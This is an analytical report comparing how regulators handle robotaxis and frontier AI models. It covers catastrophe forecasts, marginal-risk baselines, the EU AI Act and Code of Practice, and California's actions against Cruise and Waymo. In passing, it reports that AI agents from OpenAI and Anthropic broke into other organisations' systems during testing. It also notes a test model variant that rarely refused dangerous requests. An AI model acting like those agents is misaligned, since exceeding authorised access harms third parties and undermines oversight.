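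Forecasts of AI catastrophe in general vary even more, partly because people define catastrophe differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "p(doom)", a person's guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, refers to human extinction for some people and something broader for others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 with more precise questions. The median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

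An older survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, asked many more people, 2,778 AI researchers, for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5 percent, or 10 percent on one wording of the question. To address the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to respond, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. It accepts that the figures are rough guesses, but argues that policy always rests on guesses about the future, so it is better to collect them openly.

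In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years on current trends. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

| Panel | Event | Median forecast | Roughly per year |
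|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts | Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | AI-driven event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| The same AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) by 2100 | 0.03% to 0.14% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Extinction or similar | 5%, or 10% on one wording | Period varies |
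| MIT, AI experts | Catastrophic outcome, in each of 18 areas | At least 10% in five years | At least 2.1% |

If the 18 areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome in five years would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). At a constant rate, the other AI experts' forecast of 62 percent by 2050 is equivalent to about 18 percent in five years, although the event they forecast requires only 50 deaths. The MIT areas overlap and include gradual harms such as inequality, which explains some of the difference. But a regulator looking for a reference rate would still get very different standards from the two panels.

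Righetti also cites a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. No such attack caused mass deaths in that time, though insurgents in Iraq did put chlorine in truck bombs. Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as an attack, and one outcome can't refute a 50 percent forecast anyway. These surveys are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they are a much worse baseline for deciding whether to approve a particular model.

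### Marginal risk and a baseline that moves

Developers can avoid both problems by comparing a new model with models that people can already use and estimating only the marginal risk. This resembles GAMAB, the French rail rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared OpenAI's November model with earlier ones and found mixed changes but no distinct jump in biological ability. It also found a problem that comparing abilities alone would have missed. An early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. OpenAI then corrected the problem.

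GAMAB forbids any increase in risk, while a developer that relies on marginal risk may accept a small increase with each release, and these increases compound. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.3 percent, and a developer may release a model if it raises the risk by no more than 10 percent over what existing models pose. If every release raises the risk by the full 10 percent, the risk after *n* releases is 0.3 × 1.1ⁿ percent.

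| Releases | Yearly risk | Multiple of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.48% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.78% | 2.6 |
| 17 | 1.5% | 5.1 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 17.4 |

Four companies each releasing four models a year would reach 1.5 percent in just over a year without any single release breaking the rule. A safe robotaxi service can raise the standard for the next company under GAMAB, but a more dangerous AI model lowers the standard for the next developer.

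A ban on any increase would not entirely solve the problem, because tests can miss real increases. Suppose each new model doubled the odds that a beginner completes the core laboratory tasks, and developers compared it with the previous model in a trial like Hong and colleagues'. If each trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting the doubling, developers would miss three in a row about 26 percent of the time (0.64³), and the odds would by then have risen eightfold. The true chance of missing all three is somewhat lower, because a doubling becomes easier to detect as more people succeed.

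One model's marginal risk can also be close to zero when all models together add a large risk. Suppose ten equally capable models together raise the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, and an attacker needs only one of them. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers could still use the other nine. Each developer could therefore truthfully say its own model adds almost nothing, although the ten together add 1.2 percentage points.

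Even so, marginal risk measures what a decision to release a model would change. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, blocking a new one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Hong and colleagues' trial needed its internet-only group for the same reason. Without that group, a reader might have concluded that the four people who succeeded with AI's help did so because of it.

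Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk. If a new model changes only the chance that an attack succeeds, a developer can estimate the proportional increase in risk without knowing how many attackers there are or what they intend. That assumption can fail, since a more helpful model may lead more people to attempt an attack.

A fixed cap on total risk could also be unfair. A small company with a weak model might have to stay out of the market because larger companies had already used up the permitted risk.

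These are good reasons to use marginal risk when judging a single release, but they don't justify moving the baseline after each one. OpenAI avoids moving it for its second tier of biological ability by comparing models with the tools available in 2021, but it may therefore restrict a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get elsewhere. A regulator could ask for both the risk that a release adds beyond today's models and the total risk that all models have added since a fixed year. A single developer could estimate the first for its own model but not the second, which also depends on its competitors' models and on safeguards that outsiders can't fully inspect.

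## The EU AI Act's treatment of automated vehicles and of systemic-risk models

The European Union's AI Act applies to both driverless vehicles and frontier models. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act classes the software that drives a car as high-risk, but leaves nearly all the rules for that software to vehicle law. It directly regulates the most capable general-purpose models if they pose systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to such models that could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, simplifying some of its rules and postponing others.

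### Why the Act leaves vehicles to type approval

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Driving software meets these conditions. Makers of products covered by Section A of the annex, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must also meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Section B covers vehicles, aircraft and trains, but Article 2(2) exempts these products from almost all of the Act. Only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws, still apply to them.

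Article 109 of the EU AI Act is the important provision for driverless cars. It amends the vehicle safety regulation under which the Commission adopted its 2022 approval rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts further such rules for AI safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

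Article 109 puts only a light duty on the Commission, which has to consider the Act's high-risk requirements but could conclude that some of them don't suit cars, and has no deadline. The European Parliament and Council were stricter about machinery, which the omnibus moved from Section A to Section B. For machinery, the Commission must write rules that reflect the high-risk requirements and give a consistent level of protection, and the rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 109 has applied only since 27 July 2026, so it didn't govern the 2022 rule for driverless vehicles or this year's amendment on valet parking.

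Copying the high-risk requirements into vehicle law would not add a numerical limit either. Article 9 of the Act requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". The vehicle rule's test is already more definite because it compares the remaining risk with that of human driving.

Legislators separated the two groups of products because they are checked differently. The laws in Section A mostly state general requirements, and the manufacturer or an independent testing body checks that the product meets them. The AI Act works the same way, so its requirements can be added to the existing check. Under type approval, a public authority checks vehicles against detailed safety and environmental rules, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains. A second assessment under the AI Act might have reached a different conclusion about the same software. Recital 49 therefore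 calls for changing the vehicle sector's rules without interfering with its existing authorities and procedures.

Some requirements also need adapting for vehicles. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it operates and stop it if necessary. In a driverless car, that could mean a stop button for passengers, a remote operator or both. Vehicle engineers know better than the drafters of a general AI law which would work.

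Under the omnibus's new Article 60a, a member state may let manufacturers test AI in Section B products, which include vehicles, under real-world conditions before the products go on sale. The member state must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission, and each manufacturer must agree on a test plan with an authority.

### Which models pose systemic risk, and what their providers must do

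Article 51 applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters therefore crosses the threshold after

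10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹² tokens

or 8.3 trillion. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold captured every frontier model of the time. A provider, the company that puts a model on the market, can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it.

The threshold is based on how much computation went into a model, not on the probability or severity of harm. It determines only which models are subject to Article 55. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Article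 55 sets no maximum for the risk that remains.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it meets its duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

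In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. That power could have extended the Code to companies that had not signed it. The Parliament and Council reasoned that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code it finds adequate.

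### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 of the Code leaves the acceptance criteria to the provider. For each of the Code's four main risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), the provider must define measurable tiers of increasing danger. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, though they may also include estimates of risk, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must then justify why staying below a given tier, or adding certain safeguards above it, keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

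The Code largely turns the industry's capability thresholds into a regulatory method. Requiring measurable tiers improves on a bare promise to keep risk at "acceptable levels". But a measurable tier can still be lenient, and the Code doesn't specify how much risk a tier may represent.

The provider must also add a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when users connect it to better tools. The tests may have underestimated what it can do. And safeguards may fail because someone bypasses or disables them, as when Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover its contractors' conversations. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, but the Code sets no minimum size.

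Suppose two companies set a tier at the point where a model enables 20 percent of beginners to complete a laboratory task, and each has a model that enables 12 percent. The first company adds four percentage points for weaknesses in its test and three for later improvements, which gives 19 percent, so its model stays below the tier. The second adds six and four, which gives 22 percent, so it must treat its model as having reached the tier. Both could defend their margins. A fixed minimum margin would narrow the gap between them, but Anthropic has abandoned its own fixed margin as too precise.

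If the risk is unacceptable once the margin is included, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or strengthen its safeguards and assess it again. The provider makes this decision itself. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the provider must send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, and must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months. It doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

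### The two sets of rules compared

| | Driverless vehicles | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptance criterion | The manufacturer, subject to a legal ceiling of the risk from human driving | The provider, with no legal ceiling |
| Is there a number? | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, optional | None for risk |
| Approval before market entry | Required | Not required; signatories of the Code send a report |
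| Evidence | Safety argument, simulation, the authority's own track and road tests, certified safety management | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, risk modelling, description of safeguards |
| Who can force a withdrawal | National authorities and the Commission | The Commission |

Vehicle manufacturers and model providers both propose their own acceptance criteria, so the larger difference is in how regulators can respond. An approval authority can withhold approval if it finds a manufacturer's argument unconvincing. If the AI Office finds a provider's report unconvincing, it has to start a procedure against a model that may already be in use.

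A vehicle authority can check whether a criterion permits more deaths than taxis cause now. The AI Office has no such reference rate, so it must judge the provider's reasoning without that comparison.

Fines can be larger for models than for vehicles. The Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the approval rules, which comes to €45 million for a fleet of 1,500. For models, WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives a maximum of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

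### The AI Office's powers and its use of them

The duties for providers of systemic-risk models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Lawfare ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

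The omnibus did not delay them. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The delay makes little difference for cars, since those rules would not have applied to them directly.

The omnibus also gave the AI Office wider powers over chatbots, agents and other AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. During an inspection, the Office's officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Act's provisions on the underlying models do not grant these powers, and the main laboratories of OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the EU in any case.

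So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies and are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

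The office then wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. In early December, Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the first formal cases could open that month or in January. The Commission had not yet announced a fine or a withdrawal under these rules.

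These cases may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. But Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

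The Commission's position seems strong for a model that a company later sells in the EU, because the company's duties can then cover how it developed the model. The position is weaker for a model that the company never intends to release. Such a model can still cause damage from inside a laboratory, whereas a prototype car needs permission to drive on a public road.

Staffing could limit enforcement as much as the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, or about one for each company that received a request. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The omnibus requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources, subject to the ordinary budget procedure, which guarantees no particular amount.

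### A car that runs on a general-purpose model

Both sets of rules apply when a general-purpose model drives a car. In 2024, Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model based on Google's Gemini. If a developer sells a systemic-risk model to a carmaker that adapts it for driving, the developer keeps its Article 55 duties, which the AI Office enforces. The carmaker needs type approval for its vehicle and must show that the complete driving system, including the model, is no more dangerous than human driving.

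The vehicle authority remains in charge of the car even if one company makes both the car and the AI model. The omnibus gives the AI Office sole authority over many systems that companies build on their own models, but excludes those related to Annex I products. A carmaker that adapts a model would not usually become a provider of a general-purpose model, because Commission guidelines from 2025 require the changes to use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

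A carmaker could have trouble getting the information it needs for approval. Article 25 requires suppliers of AI models to agree in writing to give makers of high-risk systems the necessary information and technical access, but Article 2(2) exempts vehicles from this requirement. The carmaker has to rely on its contract and on the documentation that model providers must give every company that builds on their models.

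Under the omnibus, software that serves only user assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A dashboard assistant that recommends restaurants is therefore not high-risk, so it falls outside the Article 2(2) exemption that covers the car's steering software. The Act's ordinary rules apply to the assistant directly, including the requirement to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

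A limit on average deaths is also poorly suited to the risk that cars sharing a model will fail together. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would run for 365 million hours a year, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow 36.5 deaths a year. If a hidden flaw in the model made many cars fail at once and killed 1,000 people every 100 years, it would add an average of 10 deaths a year, and the fleet could still meet the limit if ordinary crashes killed no more than 26 people a year. The vehicle authority might notice the danger when examining the safety argument, but the model's developer is better placed to find it and could be responsible for it under Article 55. Neither set of rules clearly makes one authority responsible for the risk of simultaneous failure.

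### Whether the division makes sense

The case for separate rules is strong for vehicles. European type approval dates from 1970, so its authorities have decades of experience, and they can compare a new vehicle with a known death rate. The manufacturer also defines where and when the car will drive, which tells the authority what to test. The provider of a general-purpose model can't list everything that people will ask it to do, and a fixed test could become outdated within months. The Code lets the AI Office demand better methods as they develop, and AI Frontiers argued that the Code's concrete standards would push companies towards safer practices.

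The case against the division rests on the size of the possible harm. A fleet of 1,500 driverless vehicles working 10 hours a day would run for about 5.5 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would kill roughly one person every two years, yet it needs approval in advance. An event that kills 100,000 people would have the same expected toll if its yearly probability were about one in 180,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's biology experts put the added risk of such an event in 2028 at one in 1,000, even with safeguards, if AI could help non-experts make influenza virus. That estimate covers all AI models worldwide rather than one company's, but the expected toll it implies is about 180 times the fleet's.

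Nobody can measure a risk as small as one in 180,000, so nobody could enforce a limit set at that level. This gives defenders of the present rules a good argument against a numerical limit, but a weaker one against prior approval. Vehicle authorities can't verify a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour before launch either, yet they can refuse approval to a manufacturer whose safety argument fails. The AI Office can already evaluate models, so it could do something similar before release if it had more staff and the legal power to refuse approval.

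Prior approval would have drawbacks. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and a slow review would delay useful ones, including those that help defenders find software flaws. An office of 36 evaluators might also approve reports that it had not properly checked, which would give the public false confidence.

EU law does provide for prior approval of some AI systems. The omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for having independent testing bodies check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A facial-recognition system that a frontier developer built on its own model could need such a check, even though the model itself could go on sale without one.

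## Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026: how regulators restricted robotaxis after incidents

California has twice restricted a robotaxi company within weeks of a dangerous incident. In October 2023, the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. Cruise had also failed to tell regulators about the dragging, which makes it harder to tell how much the state was responding to the injury. In November 2026, the state barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction zone, although they hit nobody.

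### The Cruise crash and what the company left out

California divides authority over robotaxis between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test cars without a driver and to deploy them to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) decides whether a company may collect fares. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

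On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV and NHTSA the next day. By then, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it at the meetings. The staff relied on a video of the whole event to show it, but the internet connection was poor, and the DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad judgement and an adversarial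 attitude towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive them.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly because it judged that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned.

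In 2024, the utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid $500,000 under an agreement that deferred prosecution. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. A California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

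### How much was due to the injury

All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told regulators or failed to tell them, not for hitting the woman. It is harder to say why the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. For three weeks the DMV knew that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian and let the fleet keep driving, so the injury as Cruise first presented it was not enough to prompt a suspension. But the full video showed both that Cruise had not been fully open and that its software could drive off with a person under the car. An attentive human driver would have stopped to look. The DMV could reasonably have suspended the permits for that driving failure alone, even if Cruise had described it fully on the first day.

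If Cruise had been candid with the DMV, the suspension would probably have been shorter. A regulator can accept a trusted company's account of a software fix, but the DMV had reason to doubt anything Cruise submitted. Candour is less likely to have saved the company, because General Motors gave commercial reasons for closing it more than a year later. Still, Cruise fell behind during that year while Waymo kept expanding.

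On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, both opened investigations, and Waymo's service continued. But the child's injuries were far less serious than those in the San Francisco crash, so prompt disclosure can't fully explain why Waymo fared better than Cruise.

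### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's problems with school buses began with a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains that an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other vehicles will do. As a result, the software could misclassify a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as being in the bus's way, and the car could then drive past the bus. The law requires drivers to wait because children may be crossing.

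NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other incidents like the one it had examined were likely. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo had updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

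The violations continued. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

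The cars still passed school buses after the update, but they may have done so less often. The faulty behaviour had lasted about eight weeks before the fix, and the query opened almost a year after the fix. If 40 percent of the incidents happened in those eight weeks and 60 percent in the following 50, the weekly number would have fallen by about three-quarters. If all the later incidents happened before April, it would have fallen by only a little over a third. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA withholds the total from the public version of its filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

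### From construction zones to the freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. SFist (2026) quoted a passenger who wrote that the car sped through construction trucks while police gave chase, and that "these are not ready for highways."

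NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo paused freeway driving on 19 May and filed a recall on 17 June. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, before every car had the update. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of public rides in late July.

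Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Two events drew the DMV's attention. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

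On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin), where the DMV has no authority. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and it later reported the same of all 11 autumn incidents in its recall filing.

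Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one concerning the closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a police officer directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the junction update on 6 November but was still working on the freeway remedy.

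| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software, completed 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | At first, tighter weather limits and new maps |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, completed 29 June |
| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
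| 19 November 2026 | Responding wrongly to officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Software, completed 6 November |

Many of the same cars appear in every row, so adding the numbers together would count them more than once. The numbers rise mainly because the fleet grew, but also because the June recall covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, while the November recalls cover the fifth and sixth generations. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays a report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles, which is the June figure.

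### Permits, recalls and crash reports

A recalled robotaxi can stay on the road. Federal law requires a company that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA and offer a remedy. Waymo owns its cars, so it usually does this by sending them new software. NHTSA can demand information, investigate whether a remedy works and try to force a further recall, but if the company resists, the agency must show that a defect exists. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes, and Cruise's federal penalties arose from this requirement. Because NHTSA does not license robotaxi services, it cannot shut one down by suspending a permit.

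California's permit for driverless cars lets the DMV act on a danger before anyone is hurt. The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. It did not have to show that a car had hit someone, or that Waymo was more dangerous than human drivers. No such permit exists for frontier models, so California had to go to court to act against OpenAI over a hack by the company's AI agents.

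The DMV's enforcement options have become more flexible since the Cruise case. In August 2023 it asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, and in October it suspended the company's permits. In 2026 it changed Waymo's permits to exclude freeways but did not restrict the rest of the service. In April 2026 the state approved revised rules that provide for permit restrictions as well as suspension and let police cite driverless cars for traffic violations. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes.

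Under California's new rules, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At San Francisco's human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have a 71 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, so the required mileage can reveal only a badly flawed system. Regulators will have to rely mainly on the criteria for safety readiness and the duty to report data, both of which the rules also strengthen, according to Sierra Daily News.

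### What Waymo has to prove

The DMV told the Associated Press that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken "effective corrective actions" (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not given a timetable or published a pass mark, such as a maximum number of wrong entries per million miles.

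Proving through ordinary driving that a fix works would take a long time. Waymo's freeway mileage isn't public, but suppose it drives 20 million freeway miles a year. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year, or five per million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about six million freeway miles without an incident to show with 95 percent confidence that it had cut the rate by 90 percent. That would take more than three months at 20 million miles a year, and much longer now, because Waymo can test on California freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV could get an answer sooner by having Waymo drive past many known closures, or past mock ones on a test track, although the software might still fail at a layout nobody had thought to test.

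By early December 2026 the ban was still in force, Waymo had not announced a finished remedy for closed lanes, and NHTSA had not ruled on the school-bus update. Waymo continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

### Whether the ban fits a net-risk test

On city streets, Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If regulators cared only about total harm, they might seem to have no reason to restrict it over incidents in which nobody was hurt. Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated", and passengers it can't carry on freeways may travel in cars driven by humans instead.

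But that record is little evidence about freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark excludes. For a rough estimate of what the net-risk test would require there, suppose human drivers cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million freeway miles and Waymo would halve that rate if its cars never wrongly entered closed lanes. Over 20 million miles a year, it would prevent about 0.05 deaths, or one every 20 years. With 100 wrong entries a year, the deaths they caused would exceed this benefit if more than one entry in 2,000 killed someone. Eleven entries without a collision can't rule that out, because they are consistent with a collision risk as high as 24 percent per entry.

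These inputs are guesses, but even large changes to them wouldn't change the result. Freeways are already the safest roads per mile, so a modest fleet can't save many lives there, and the ban does little harm while Waymo works on a fix. The calculation would be different for a ban on the whole service, or for a fleet a hundred times as large.

The average can also hide the transfer of risk that Koopman warns about, in this case to road crews. The DMV gave their presence as its reason for the ban. Shared software adds to their risk because many cars can make the same mistake. On 18 May, seven Waymos made similar mistakes in the same area.

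Waymo doesn't judge its own cars by net risk alone either. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and still decided to recall the cars for doing the same. The company told Bloomberg Government (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025) that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but that this did not excuse the behaviour.

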